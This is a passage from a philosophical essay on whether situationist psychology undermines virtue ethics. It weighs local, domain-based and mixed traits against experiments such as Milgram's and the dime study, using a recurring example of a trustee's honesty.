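Doris's advice to avoid tempting situations, such as the candlelit dinner, follows from this view. He adds that the important decision often comes earlier than people think. Someone who would struggle to behave well after the wine has been poured may find it easy to decline the invitation over the phone, where the pressure is low. He concludes that we have a duty to think ahead about how situations will affect us, and that we should often blame people more for carelessly accepting the invitation than for weakness later in the evening.

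He admits that the advice has limits. People who know about Milgram's experiments are unlikely to obey in a very similar laboratory, but they may not recognise the same pressure in a seminar or a business meeting. Some influences are also too slight to notice in advance.

It is less clear that the advice needs local traits. Anyone can decline the dinner simply because wine and candlelight weaken people's resolve. Upton (2009), in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, objects that Doris has not shown we must attribute traits to people to get the benefits he promises. Local traits would help most where people differ. A woman who knows that she is loyal to her husband only when sober could safely accept a lunch without wine, while someone else might have to refuse that too.

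Peter Goldie also accepts that character is fragmented, but he hopes people can use situations to repair it. Someone who is sociable only in certain company, and likes being so, can keep seeking out surroundings that encourage sociability until they become sociable in other situations too. Webber reports that this method requires two "executive virtues", circumspection and strength of will. But a person would need both in many different kinds of situation, so the method seems to depend on the sort of broad trait that Goldie thinks people lack.

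### Wider traits, friendlier to virtue

Other philosophers agree that traits are narrower than Aristotle supposed but draw the boundaries more generously than Doris does.

Neera Badhwar ties virtues to domains of life, such as a profession or a family. In the encyclopedia entry *Moral Character* (2013), she gives the example of a courageous judge who is an unkind mother. She accepts Aristotle's view that the virtues come together, but only within a single domain, so the judge must also be just and have the other virtues that judging requires. She considers global virtue psychologically impossible because it would take a deeper understanding of oneself, other people and human institutions than anyone could acquire in one lifetime.

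She also denies that Doris's narrow traits could ever be virtues, because virtue involves understanding, and understanding has to be general to some degree. Someone who can use only one Russian sentence correctly, for example, does not understand Russian. This is a good reason not to call helpfulness after finding a dime a virtue, but it does not show that people have broader traits.

Doris doubts that virtues occur together, even within a domain. In *Character and Consistency* he cites the queen who says "Let them eat cake". She is not lying to her subjects, but she is hardly compassionate, and both facts concern the same domain, how she rules. He also describes a scholar who is honest and diligent in research but not in teaching. Badhwar could treat research and teaching as separate domains, but if she divides domains whenever conduct differs, her virtues will become narrower and more like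 Doris's local traits.

Robert Adams also thinks that ordinary people have virtues. In *A theory of virtue* (2010), he rejects the rarity reply and holds that real virtues "are not extremely rare". He can say this because he expects less of them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Theory of Virtue*, he thinks a virtue divides into modules, or "micro-virtues", for distinct sorts of situation. Physical courage and moral courage are examples, so a soldier who is brave under fire may be afraid to contradict a superior. Ethika Politika's *Virtue as ‘Being for the Good’* (2014) adds that Adams recognises probabilistic traits, which are similar across situations. He concedes that virtues are frail and that a powerful situation can overcome them. A frail virtue could still improve someone's average conduct, but it offers less assurance in an emergency.

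Maria Merritt holds that the relevant features of a situation are social. She reasons that if bad conduct varies with the situation, so does good conduct, and that people who behave well usually do so with the support of those around them. Aristotelians want a virtue that would survive the loss of this support. According to Upton, Merritt replies that people could become this self-sufficient only by withdrawing from much of what matters in their social lives. A situation in Merritt's sense can therefore be as broad as a marriage, a firm or a congregation, and predictions of conduct based on it should hold for as long as the relationships last.

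In *Situational Traits of Character*, Upton defends traits such as honesty with close friends and compassion when in a good mood. She objects that Doris's local traits are only tendencies to behave in certain ways, whereas hers include the beliefs, motives and feelings behind the behaviour. Her main purpose is to judge people fairly. Someone who is honest with friends and dishonest with clients deserves credit for the honesty, whatever the experiments show. Some of her traits are hard to use for prediction, because the mother cannot know what mood the trustee will be in next March.

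The more broadly a trait's situation is defined, the more cases a forecast can cover. Suppose the trustee has behaved honestly for years. The table illustrates each account with a trait that this record might reveal and a change that could leave the mother unable to predict the trustee's behavior.

| Account | What marks off a situation | Trait the record might reveal | Change that ends the forecast |
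|---|---|---|---|
| Doris | A specific combination of circumstances | Honest in quarterly accounts when an auditor is due | The auditor resigns |
| Upton | A relationship, a mood or a similar condition | Honest with close friends | He quarrels with the family |
| Merritt | A social setting | Honest among his present partners | The partnership breaks up |
| Adams | A broad sort of challenge | Honest about money | The son asks a painful question about his mother |
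| Badhwar | A domain of life | Honest, just and kind in his profession | His own family needs money |

Even a whole domain has unclear boundaries. If the trustee stole from the fund to pay for his daughter's operation, the theft would be professional misconduct, but the pressure to steal would come from his family life. It is unclear which domain's virtues should have prevented it.

### Too many traits to use

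Webber (2007), in *Character, global and local*, argues that nobody could make practical use of traits as narrow as Doris's. Labels such as "compassion when in a hurry" make using them look easier than it is, because real situations combine many features. A man may need help while an authority is giving contrary orders and a passive bystander looks on. The bystander and the victim may each be a friend or a stranger, and there may or may not be time to spare. If a small change in the situation can bring a different trait into play, each combination needs its own entry in the inventory of traits.

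With *n* features, each either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ kinds of situation. Ten features give 1,024 kinds, and twenty give more than a million.

Someone who met one of the 1,024 kinds each day, at random and with equal probability, would take about 7,700 days on average, or 21 years, to meet every kind. Even then, a single occasion would not show that the person behaves the same way each time. Webber calls this a "combinatorial explosion" and says that anyone who wanted to improve their character or choose situations wisely would have to keep a vast database of past situations and conduct. His objection therefore counts against both Doris's psychology and his practical advice, at least where the advice relies on knowing one's own traits.

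Doris could reply that most features make no difference to most people. If only four of the ten affect the trustee, there are 16 kinds of situation to learn about, which is manageable. There is some evidence for this. In *A plague on both your houses*, Alfano notes that the studies in which seemingly trivial factors had large effects replicate poorly or not at all. If finding a dime makes no difference, for example, there is no need for separate traits for when people have found one and when they haven't.

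This reply weakens the case for local traits, though, because such studies were a large part of the reason for dividing traits so finely. The mother would also still have to discover which four features matter to this trustee, which may differ from those that matter to his neighbour.

### Inclinations that compete

Webber instead keeps broad traits but changes what we expect of them. He defines a trait as a disposition to have an inclination of about the same strength whenever a situation has a certain feature. Several features can produce conflicting inclinations at once, and the person acts on the strongest. Milgram's volunteers were inclined to spare the learner but more strongly inclined to defer to the experimenter, and Webber takes their sweating and shaking as signs of the weaker inclination.

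He explains the seminary experiment in the same way, as a conflict between compassion and punctuality. Doris had objected that the demands of punctuality are slight compared with the duty to check on a man in distress. Webber can answer with his distinction between traits and virtues. The students may have lacked the virtue of compassion, which would have made them stop, but still had some compassion that was too weak to outweigh their punctuality.

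These inclinations are broad, but they are not global traits in the sense Doris attacks, because a person can have them without acting on them. Webber can therefore accept every result Doris cites.

His theory needs far fewer facts about a person. With ten features, one might need only ten strengths instead of 1,024 separate entries. It might also predict behavior in new situations, as long as each feature in them is familiar. Suppose that the trustee's inclination to be honest has strength 6, his loyalty to his business partners 4 and his dread of public failure 3. He acts honestly if only one of the other two motives opposes his honesty. If his firm is about to collapse, both may incline him to borrow from the fund, and if their strengths add up, they outweigh his honesty by 7 to 6 and he takes the money.

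The mother could make that forecast only if she knew the numbers. If she had only seen honesty outweigh each rival separately, its strength might equally be 8, and it would prevail again. She would need to know by how much honesty outweighed each rival, and whether inclinations add up in this way.

As a direct test, Webber suggests observing a few people over a long period, working out how strong their inclinations are and seeing whether these predict what they do in new situations. He concedes that this would require watching people's public and private lives without their knowledge, which is neither practical nor ethical.

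Instead he relies on experiments that Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen conducted with white male students at the University of Michigan, some from the southern United States and some from the north. In a corridor, a man working with the experimenters bumped into some of the students and insulted them. Nisbett and Cohen then measured the effects in several ways:

- **Stories.** The students completed a story in which a man sees a friend trying to kiss his fiancée. Of the insulted southerners, 75 per cent had the man injure or threaten the friend, compared with 20 per cent of southerners whom nobody had insulted. The insult made no significant difference to northerners.
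- **Hormones.** Levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by 79 per cent in insulted southerners and 42 per cent in other southerners. The figures for northerners were 33 and 39 per cent. Testosterone also rose most in the insulted southerners.
- **Giving way.** A very large man then walked towards each student in the corridor. Insulted southerners stepped aside at about three feet and other southerners at about nine. Insulted northerners gave way at about six feet and the others at five and a half.

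Webber infers that many southerners have a strong inclination to respond violently to insults, which other inclinations restrained during the experiment. This one disposition would explain all three results, and why white men in the rural south commit more homicides arising from arguments than their northern counterparts do. If traits were only links between a stimulus and a response, he argues, the results from the story and the corridor would come from two unrelated traits, and neither would have anything to do with homicide.

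The experiments support the idea that something inside a person connects an insult to several kinds of response. But they compare groups after one kind of provocation, so they do not show that any individual's inclination is equally strong in different settings, or that measured strengths would predict which inclination prevails when a new combination arises.

The theory also risks being able to explain any conduct. If a supposedly compassionate man walks past someone in need, one can always say that a stronger inclination outweighed his compassion. A fair test would estimate the strengths of his inclinations from how he acts when some combinations of features are present, then predict how he will act when others are. Webber would be right if the predictions succeeded. If they failed because, say, hurry affected the man only when he was alone, the particular combinations would matter, and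 Doris's long inventory of traits would be harder to avoid.

### What a local trait explains

A different objection is that local traits explain nothing. Doris raises it himself with the example of Alberta, who is often taciturn but reliably sociable at office parties. If someone asks why she was sociable at the last one, it doesn't help much to answer that she has the trait of office-party sociability, because we inferred that trait from how she behaves at office parties.

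Doris replies that calling Alberta "sociable" would be hardly more informative, and that we can always fill in the motives, goals and values behind a local trait. Swanson thinks filling them in leads to a dilemma. If we mention only Alberta's office motives and office goals, the explanation is still circular. If we mention her wider goals in life, those goals explain what she does and the local trait becomes unnecessary.

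Swanson illustrates the second possibility with Jane, who knows all her children's shoe sizes and the names of their toy animals. She knows these things because she wants to be a good parent and therefore pays attention to her children's lives, not because she has a special toy-naming trait. This explanation also lets us expect that in a few years, when the children have outgrown the toys, Jane will know the names of their teachers.

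But Jane also yells at her husband in front of the children. Her wish to be a good parent does not explain that, and would have led us to predict the opposite. A full description of Jane seems to need both her broad goal and the situations in which she falls short of it, so Swanson is too quick to call the local traits unnecessary.

The objection is also less of a problem for prediction than for explanation. We can predict that Alberta will be sociable at the next office party without knowing why. But we can't use a trait defined by office parties to predict whether she will be sociable at dinner with a client.

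The best reply is that we can reason from similar cases. A colleague's leaving drinks are enough like an office party to support a reasonable guess, and a client dinner is somewhat less like one. This is sensible, but Doris can't easily rely on it, because he holds that people may behave differently in "surprisingly similar" situations. We would first have to know which similarities matter to Alberta. She may be at ease with people she knows, or she may enjoy any gathering where nobody discusses work. Psychologists who study if-then profiles look for such patterns, but a pattern that covers parties, drinks and dinners is already broader than the traits Doris describes.

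### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Doris has a stronger reply. Most people move between the same few settings, so they do not meet the 1,024 kinds of situation equally often, and a short inventory may cover nearly everything they do. He also uses this repetition to explain why we believe in global traits. Even close friends see each other on a limited range of occasions, and they may credit character for consistency that circumstances produce.

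Over fifteen years the trustee will prepare 60 quarterly accounts. Suppose that 57 of them fall in familiar conditions, in which he acts honestly 98 per cent of the time, and that three fall in conditions nobody has seen him face. If *q* is his unknown chance of acting honestly in those three, the expected share of honest accounts is:

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × *q*

Even if the mother knows nothing about *q*, this must lie between 93 and 98 per cent. She can make a good average prediction, and a good single-act prediction for any ordinary quarter. But she has no assurance about the three unfamiliar quarters, when he might empty the fund.

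A wider trait would help her there. If the trustee is honest throughout his professional life, as Badhwar's account allows, the mother can expect him to stay honest when the auditor resigns. But she then assumes that someone who behaves honestly under supervision will do so without it, which is the kind of consistency Doris denies. Calling both situations parts of one domain does not make that assumption true. Webber reports that, in Hartshorne and May's study, children who cheated in one exam were likely to cheat in the next, but their cheating seemed unrelated to whether they would steal unattended money.

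## The reply that the experiments tested the wrong behaviour

In *Errors about errors* (2002), the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the situationists' experimental results for the sake of argument but denies that the experiments tested the traits virtue ethicists care about. He argues that situationists overlook differences such as that between a child who steals stray coins and one who pockets them believing that anyone who finds loose change can keep it. If he is right, broad traits such as honesty might be common, and the results would give no reason to call virtue rare or traits local.

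### What the experiments left out

Sreenivasan accuses the situationists of neglecting three things:

- The subject's construal, meaning how the subject understands the situation. An experimenter may set up a test of honesty that the subject does not recognise as one.
- How closely the behaviour bears on the trait. What people do with coins they find on the floor has much less to do with honesty than whether they lie under oath.
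- The normative side of virtue, meaning whether the subject had good reason to act that way. Someone who lies to a murderer about where the victim is hiding has not shown a lack of honesty.

Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, explains that a study can therefore show that people lack a trait only if it looks at a range of behaviour and satisfies all three conditions.

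The dropped-papers experiment is easy to criticise. Someone leaving a phone booth may assume that a stranger would rather gather her own papers, or may not notice them. The favour is also so small that refusing it is weak evidence of whether a person would sit up all night with a sick friend. Some of those who walked on were presumably in a hurry.

Having a bus to catch cannot explain the result. Isen and Levin planted the dimes, so there is no reason to think that the people who found nothing were busier than those who found ten cents. The small size of the favour doesn't help the reply much either, because even a small favour should not depend on finding a coin. A more promising explanation is that the two groups construed the situation differently. Finding a dime may put people in a good mood, and people in a good mood may notice more of what is happening around them.

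Sreenivasan's complaints have less force against Milgram. The volunteers' distress suggests that they understood what they were doing. Refusing to torture someone is about as central to compassion as any behaviour. The volunteers may have felt obliged to finish a study they had agreed to take part in, but that is a poor reason to give 450 volts to a man with heart trouble.

Montmarquet accepts that a strong reason to act otherwise can excuse someone, but he doubts whether their construal of the situation can. If McDowell is right, part of being generous is seeing that a situation calls for generosity. On that view, the hurried seminary students who did not take in the man's distress showed a lack of virtue, and acting well in the situation as they understood it is no defence. Harman compares how people act in circumstances they perceive in the same way. Kupperman uses the same idea to reply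 that a difference in what two people perceive may itself be a difference in character.

Montmarquet's objection seems right, but construal still matters. A student who had heard that psychologists were staging accidents on campus that week could have walked past the man without being callous. A misunderstanding excuses someone if a good person could easily have made the same mistake. To decide whether a good person could have, we need to make a moral judgement as well as know what the student thought.

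### Two meanings of consistency

Webber (2006), in *Character, Consistency, and Classification*, argues that Sreenivasan's criticisms miss Doris's argument. Sreenivasan concentrates on Hartshorne and May's study of honesty in schoolchildren, but according to Webber, Doris's case rests on experiments with a different structure. Sreenivasan and Doris both use the phrase "cross-situational consistency" without defining it, and they mean different things by it.

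The designs of the studies suggest the two meanings. Hartshorne and May gave the same children several tests and checked whether those who behaved honestly on one also did so on the others. Milgram, like Latané and Rodin, put different people in different versions of a situation and looked at how much the version affected their behaviour.

People can be consistent in one of these ways and not the other. Suppose ten people each face many easy temptations and many hard ones. They resist between 90 and 99 per cent of the easy ones but only between 10 and 19 per cent of the hard ones, and they rank in the same order on both. A researcher who compared the rankings would find perfect consistency, while Doris would find that their honesty usually fails under pressure. A mother choosing between two of these people could use the ranking to pick the better trustee, but she would have no assurance that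 either would resist a hard temptation.

Webber concludes that Sreenivasan has not blocked Doris's argument, and that Milgram's study, Doris's most reliable evidence, is "entirely immune" to the objections. Sreenivasan replied in 2008 in *Character and consistency: Still more errors*. Webber is right that the objections do little to weaken Milgram's study on the usual account of the experiment. Whether the study is entirely immune depends on what the volunteers believed about the shocks, which later researchers have questioned.

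### Virtue as responsiveness to reasons

Kamtekar and Annas think the situationists have misunderstood what a virtue is. For Annas, a virtue is a disposition that people develop through their choices and exercise by reasoning about what to do, so it is unlike a mindless habit. Kamtekar likewise holds that practical wisdom governs how a virtuous person responds.

On this view, we should expect a virtuous person's outward conduct to vary. An honest trustee tells the boy exactly how much is in the fund but tells an inquisitive salesman nothing. A brave person sometimes fights and sometimes runs away. An observer who only counted disclosures or fights would find both people inconsistent. Kamtekar therefore holds that we should judge consistency by a person's own values, goals and plans, which may make sense of conduct that looks erratic from outside.

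Swanson turns this into a criticism of Doris. She points out that Aristotle's virtues are rational dispositions: virtuous people act and feel as they do because of what they judge to be good in the particular case. Doris mentions Aristotle's emphasis on deliberation only in a note. He accepts that perception and motive help to produce virtuous conduct, but he treats accounts of them as complements to his own, which still focuses mainly on behaviour.

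Doris can accept more of this than Swanson suggests. Doris's definition refers to behaviour relevant to the trait, and keeping quiet in front of a salesman can be honest. So the two sides can agree about the trustee. They disagree about people who seem to have behaved badly, and in their case the appeal to practical wisdom works only if they were responding to a reason.

Some of the hurried seminary students may have walked past the man in the doorway because they weighed his needs against their promise to give a talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this explanation does not fit the students who failed to notice him. It fits the phone booth experiment even less well, because nobody would justify walking past a woman's scattered papers by saying that the coin slot had been empty.

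In a joint 2010 chapter, Merritt, Doris and Harman also attack the idea that practical reasoning could unify a person's character, citing experiments to argue that practical reasoning is itself fragmented. Snow (2013), in *May You Live in Interesting Times*, finds the chapter useful but far from impartial. Their argument is still serious, because a person can deliberate only about what he has noticed. If being late keeps a student from noticing that someone needs help, he cannot use his wisdom to decide whether to help.

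### Conflicting virtues and the fear of embarrassment

Other defenders of virtue, including Robert Solomon and Kristján Kristjánsson, suggest that the participants were acting on a different virtue from the one the experiments were testing. Perhaps Milgram's volunteers were compassionate, but obedience seemed more important to them at the time. Perhaps the people who heard the crash in the next room trusted the stranger beside them, who did not seem worried. A more cautious version of the argument is that Doris and Harman have not ruled this out.

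This differs from Webber's theory of competing inclinations, because Webber does not say that the inclination that prevailed was a virtue. In one of Milgram's versions, two authorities gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and the volunteers stopped there or one step later. That fits the idea that deference kept people going in the standard version, but it does not make the deference a virtue. Willingness to follow a reasonable instruction is a good quality, but someone who follows instructions while a man screams for release has put deference above something far more important. Aristotelians in particular should hesitate to call this deference a virtue, since they expect practical wisdom to settle such conflicts correctly.

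In other cases the reading is more plausible. Trusting a calm companion is often sensible when it is unclear what has happened, and a good person might briefly make that mistake. The reading becomes less plausible as the cries of pain continue.

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver offered a less flattering explanation in 2005. They argued that the participants were confused and afraid of embarrassment, and that people do not realise how strong this fear is. Someone who rushes into the next room may look foolish if nothing is wrong. A volunteer who stops giving shocks has to tell a scientist to his face that the experiment is wrong. Sabini and Silver were replying to some situationist psychologists who had written as though "situational forces" explained behaviour better than anything in people's minds.

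This improves our predictions. We can expect people to have trouble doing the right thing when it means making a scene or contradicting somebody in charge, whether in a laboratory, at the office or at dinner. The mother might worry less about whether her trustee would steal and more about whether he could refuse if a senior partner proposed, in front of colleagues, that they borrow from the fund for a week.

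This reply does little to rescue compassion. Sabini and Silver concede that features with no moral significance in themselves influenced behaviour in the experiments. A person who leaves a woman crying in pain for fear of looking silly has a psychological disposition, perhaps even a broad trait, but it isn't a virtue. It also isn't clear why picking up papers would embarrass someone who hadn't found a dime, or why finding one would make it less embarrassing.

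### The cognitive-affective model

To better explain how traits work, Snow and Russell use the cognitive-affective personality system, a psychological model that Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda set out in 1995. Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* had made him the best-known critic of traits in psychology, but in 1973 he complained that readers had misunderstood it and that he had never meant that individual differences were unimportant.

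The model explains behaviour in four steps:

1. Each person has lasting expectations, desires, goals, plans and ways of interpreting events. Mischel and Shoda call these cognitive-affective units.
2. Some features of a situation mean something to that person and activate some of the units. For one boy, teasing may bring on a wish to hurt whoever is teasing him, while another boy wants to run away.
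3. The active units affect one another. The first boy's anger may grow as he recalls earlier insults, or a wish to stay out of trouble may hold it back. What he does depends on how this turns out.
4. The units stay organised in much the same way over time, so similar features tend to produce similar responses.

The result is an if-then profile, a person's stable pattern of responding differently to different kinds of situation. Mischel and Shoda call it a behavioural signature.

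Mischel and his colleagues looked for such profiles at a summer treatment camp for children. They recorded how aggressively each child behaved in several kinds of situation, such as being teased or approached by another child, or warned by an adult. One child was unlikely to become verbally aggressive when teased, while another reacted quite differently. The children's behaviour also changed from one situation to the next, as the model predicts even when a child's personality stays the same.

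Invented figures for two children show why a profile can be more useful than an average.

| Situation | Chance that Ann is aggressive | Chance that Ben is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Another child teases them | 10% | 50% |
| Another child approaches them | 30% | 30% |
| An adult warns them | 50% | 10% |

If the three situations are equally common, both children are aggressive 30 per cent of the time, and a researcher who recorded only averages would call them equally aggressive. A counsellor who knew their profiles would expect aggression from Ben when other children tease him and from Ann when an adult tells her off. Knowing the profiles therefore improves predictions of single acts, even though the children's averages are the same.

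Each row of the table could be a local trait, which would seem to support Doris, but Snow and Russell reach a different conclusion because of how the model sorts situations. Mischel distinguishes a situation's nominal features, which any observer could list, from the features that matter psychologically to the person in it. A bowling alley and an office have few nominal features in common, but a man who feels criticised in both may respond just as defensively in each.

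The same could be true of honesty. Suppose a trustee has a lasting belief that the money belongs to the boy, a wish to give him what he is owed and a habit of asking how each decision will affect him. Anything that puts the money at risk might activate this cluster of units, whether in a bank, in court or at a family dinner. The trustee would then have a broad disposition that explains what he does and accounts for many different if-then statements, which is close to what Aristotelians mean by a virtue.

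The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that one can build broad traits from the model, but points out that the model does not show whether people have them. A cluster of units may be broad or narrow. It may also be bad or morally neutral, like a fear of rats that a person has both in the bedroom and at the office. Doris's imaginary woman who helps only after finding a dime has an if-then profile too. So a situationist can accept nearly everything in the model and still hold that most people lack the traditional virtues.

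In 1999 the psychologist John Johnson made the more basic criticism that Mischel and Shoda had mostly given new names to beliefs, desires and abilities, which everyone already uses to explain behaviour. This is a little harsh, because keeping systematic records of children in several situations goes beyond common sense. But his criticism does mean that virtue ethicists gain less from the theory than its vocabulary suggests. To show that people have broad virtues, they would need evidence that a cluster such as the trustee's stays active across banks, courtrooms and dinners.

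### How the classic experiments have fared

Sreenivasan took the results as given, but some of them now look much weaker than they did when Doris and Harman first used them.

Snow objects that Merritt, Doris and Harman reported the dime study's results as percentages, which hide how few people took part. The sample was small, but so large a gap is most unlikely to be due to chance in who walked by. The failed replications are more damaging. Blevins and Murphy in 1974, and Weyant and Clark in 1977, repeated the study and found that the dime made no difference. Philosophers should stop citing a 22-fold effect of ten cents as though it were secure.

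The Stanford prison experiment has lost even more credibility. It was supposed to show that ordinary students became cruel simply because they had the role of guard. In 2018 the journalist Ben Blum drew attention to a recording in which one of the organisers urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. If the guards were partly doing what the organisers asked, we can learn little from the study about the effect of the role alone.

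Milgram's results are sturdier, but historians and psychologists have used his archive at Yale to question what the results mean. Some volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, which raises Sreenivasan's complaint about construal again. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues published an analysis that Milgram's assistant had made decades earlier. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, the volunteers who fully believed the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average than the others.

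Figures in Milgram's 1974 book indicate that disbelief accounts for only part of the obedience. In a follow-up questionnaire, 62.5 per cent of those who had defied the experimenter said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, compared with 48 per cent of those who had obeyed. Together with the overall figure of 56 per cent, these figures imply that about 37 per cent of the full believers went to the last switch, against about 44 per cent of everyone who answered. Disbelief may account for less of the obedience than the answers suggest, because people who had obeyed had a motive to say afterwards that they never quite believed the shocks were painful.

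The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have used the volunteers' comments to argue that many continued because they identified with the scientific project and wanted to help it succeed. Their argument gives some support to the philosophers who speak of competing virtues, since these volunteers thought they were doing something worthwhile. It is less reassuring, because people sincerely devoted to a cause can do great harm for it.

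Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging about bystanders. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed 219 security-camera recordings of aggressive incidents in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them. People in trouble on a city street can therefore usually expect someone to help.

This does not mean that any particular person is likely to help. On average, 3.76 of 16.29 bystanders intervened, or about 23 per cent. Even if each of 16 bystanders had only a 14 per cent chance of stepping in, independently of the rest, somebody would do so about nine times in ten. The recordings are consistent with most people holding back on most occasions. Some may have had a good reason to hold back, because they saw that others were already dealing with the problem.

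In their encyclopedia entry on moral psychology, Doris and Stephen Stich do not think that failed replications settle the matter. They advise philosophers to look for trends across many kinds of evidence rather than rely on a few studies, and add that most of the scientists involved accept that behaviour is highly sensitive to situations. This is sound advice, but it changes the argument, because Doris and Harman put great weight on how trivial the influences were. Hurry, authority and other people's passivity are not trivial in the way a dime is, so a defender of virtue can more easily present them as real obstacles to acting well, but still has to explain why so many people fail to overcome them.

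### When only the agent can tell

The appeal to the agent's point of view is too permissive if his interpretation alone decides what counts as consistent, because almost any sequence of acts will then count as consistent. Suppose the trustee takes money from the fund when his firm is in trouble. He may see this as a short loan that will protect the business and therefore, in the long run, the boy. He refused a similar loan last year because he disliked the partner who proposed it, but he now remembers the refusal as prudent. From his own standpoint, he has been loyal and sensible throughout.

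Alzola (2012), in *The Possibility of Virtue*, argues that psychologists cannot infer virtues from overt behaviour. This is plausible, since the man who is honest only because an accountant inspects the books behaves just like an honest man. But if overt behaviour cannot show that people lack virtue, it cannot easily show that they have it either. The friend who tells the mother that the trustee is honest has also seen only what he does and says. A defence of character that rules out experiments as evidence may therefore rule out ordinary experience of people too.

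Kamtekar does not have to go that far. A virtuous person's outlook has to be good as well as coherent, so she can say that the trustee's story about the loan is self-deception. Montmarquet's point about the seminary students leads to the same answer. This rules out the view that any construal is acceptable, but an observer now has to predict a person's construal too.

Let *c* be the chance that the trustee will see a situation as one that calls for honesty. Let *r* be the chance that he acts honestly when he sees it that way, and *b* the chance that he does so when he doesn't. Then:

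P(he acts honestly) = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Suppose *r* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.5. If he recognises 70 per cent of the relevant situations, he will act honestly about 82 per cent of the time. If stress and self-interest reduce the share he recognises to 30 per cent, the figure falls to about 64 per cent. The mother is then considerably worse off, although by his own account he is exactly as consistent as before, since *r* has not changed.

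So the defenders are right that *r* matters, and that experimenters who ignore construal may underestimate it. Someone with a low *r* has worse problems than someone with a high *r*, who may improve a great deal by learning to notice more. But to rely on the trustee, the mother needs both *r* and *c*, including *c* for situations that neither of them has yet imagined.

### What a fair test would measure

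A fair test would have to find out how people understand a situation without inferring it from what they then do. Darley and Batson asked their students about this, but only afterwards, when the students might have been making excuses. *A plague on both your houses* suggests a better approach, which is to vary whether people are in the conditions that ought to bring out a disposition or only believe they are. For example, some trustees could learn that a payment will leave a child short of money, while others make the same payment without knowing this. If the knowledge makes no difference to what they do, it is hard to say they were responding to the child's interests.

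The researchers would also have to decide beforehand which behaviour is central to the trait and which reasons would excuse an exception. Otherwise they could always find a competing virtue once they knew the results. To do this, they would only need to list a few reasons that a sensible person might offer, such as a medical emergency, and check that none applies. They would not have to agree with every participant about ethics.

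Montmarquet adds that a test should measure how much pressure it takes to make someone behave badly. Even if everyone gives in eventually, some people withstand more pressure than others. Suppose being 20 minutes late would make one seminary student walk past the man, while being one minute late would be enough for another. If an experiment makes both half an hour late, neither stops, and they look the same. Montmarquet overstates how uniform Milgram's results were when he writes that virtually everyone eventually went along. In experiment 5, 14 of the 40 volunteers did not, and their refusal supports his point that people differ.

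He also thinks that experiments test people outside the projects in which their character shows best. Someone may run a charity with great care for years and be no more helpful than average when a stranger drops some papers. People also choose many of their situations. Montmarquet pays his bills on the first of each month, while his imaginary neighbour runs up debts by spending heavily on mistresses. Montmarquet might behave almost as badly in the neighbour's position, but his character helps explain why he is not in it. What people do afterwards matters too. Two volunteers who both went to 450 volts might respond very differently when they learned what the experiment was about.

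A study of trustees along these lines would follow their work for several years and record which risks they avoided, how much pressure each resisted and whether they admitted their mistakes. This would be fairer to the trustees than watching them for an afternoon in a laboratory, and it should give much better average predictions. But a trustee who has avoided trouble for years has seldom shown how he behaves when he is in it. To learn that, the researchers would still need to observe him in a diagnostic situation that he did not choose.

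## Broad traits that are neither virtues nor vices

If only one trustee in twenty is fully honest, the mother's forecast depends mostly on what the other nineteen are like, and the rarity reply does not describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three possible descriptions: most people have vices, local traits, or mixed traits. Christian Miller, who has defended the rarity reply, argues for mixed traits. These are global traits that combine good and bad dispositions, so they are neither virtues nor vices. Someone with a mixed trait may sincerely care about people in distress, but may also help in order to stop feeling guilty, or hold back for fear of looking foolish.

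### What makes people more or less helpful

Miller (2010), in *Character Traits, Social Psychology and Impediments to Helping Behavior*, describes a "global helping trait" that he thinks many people have. It has no effect most of the time, but certain states of mind activate it:

1. A person feels guilt, embarrassment, empathy or a moderately good mood.
2. This produces a motive, such as a wish to be rid of the guilt.
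3. The person believes that helping someone would serve this motive better than anything else available.
4. The person therefore wants to help and becomes more likely to do so.

Other states make people less likely to help. Miller's list includes anger, fear of embarrassment, fear of blame and uncertainty about what is happening.

Regan and colleagues demonstrated the effect of guilt in 1972. They gave people a chance to tell a shopper that her bag was leaking candy. Of those who believed they had just broken someone's camera, 55 per cent told her, compared with about 15 per cent of the others.

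In a 1982 study of empathy, Toi and Batson played psychology students an interview with Carol, a fictional classmate who had broken both legs and needed help with her lecture notes. Of the students asked to listen objectively, 33 per cent volunteered to help, compared with 71 per cent of those asked to imagine how Carol felt. Carol was going to study at home for the rest of the term, so anyone who refused would not have to face her. Miller concludes that the students who empathised helped mainly for her sake.

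A bad mood can make people more or less likely to help. In 1978 Weyant told some participants that they had done badly on a test, then asked them and a control group to volunteer for charity work. The work varied in how rewarding and how demanding it was.

| Charity work | Volunteered in a bad mood | Volunteered in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits, low costs | 71% | 33% |
| High benefits, high costs | 29% | 33% |
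| Low benefits, low costs | 33% | 33% |
| Low benefits, high costs | 5% | 29% |

These figures make sense if sad people want to cheer themselves up and help others when that seems an easy way to do so, though they look erratic if we ask only whether sad people are helpful.

Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini tested this explanation in 1984. They had participants recall sad experiences and take a placebo, and told half of them that the drug would keep their present mood from changing. Everyone could then volunteer to make phone calls for a blood charity. Among people who thought their mood could change, 58 per cent of the sad participants volunteered, against 33 per cent of the controls. Among those who thought it could not, 42 per cent of both groups volunteered. This is good evidence that the theory can predict behaviour in advance, because if sadness increased helping for some reason other than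 seeking relief, it should have done so even when participants thought their mood could not change.

Miller also relies on studies of pleasant smells and good moods, which resemble the dime experiment and may be no more reliable. The evidence on guilt looks stronger. Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, reports that people were more generous when they knew how their choices would harm others. According to AlphaGalileo's *Guilt makes us more prosocial*, the study had nearly 8,000 participants, and many avoided guilt by choosing not to learn the consequences. Shame about what others might think had little effect. This result fits less well with the importance Miller gives to embarrassment, though shame and embarrassment are not quite the same.

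### Why Miller abandons Aristotle's scale

Someone with Miller's helping trait is not compassionate, because a compassionate person would tell a shopper that her bag is leaking candy even without first feeling guilty about a camera they think they broke.

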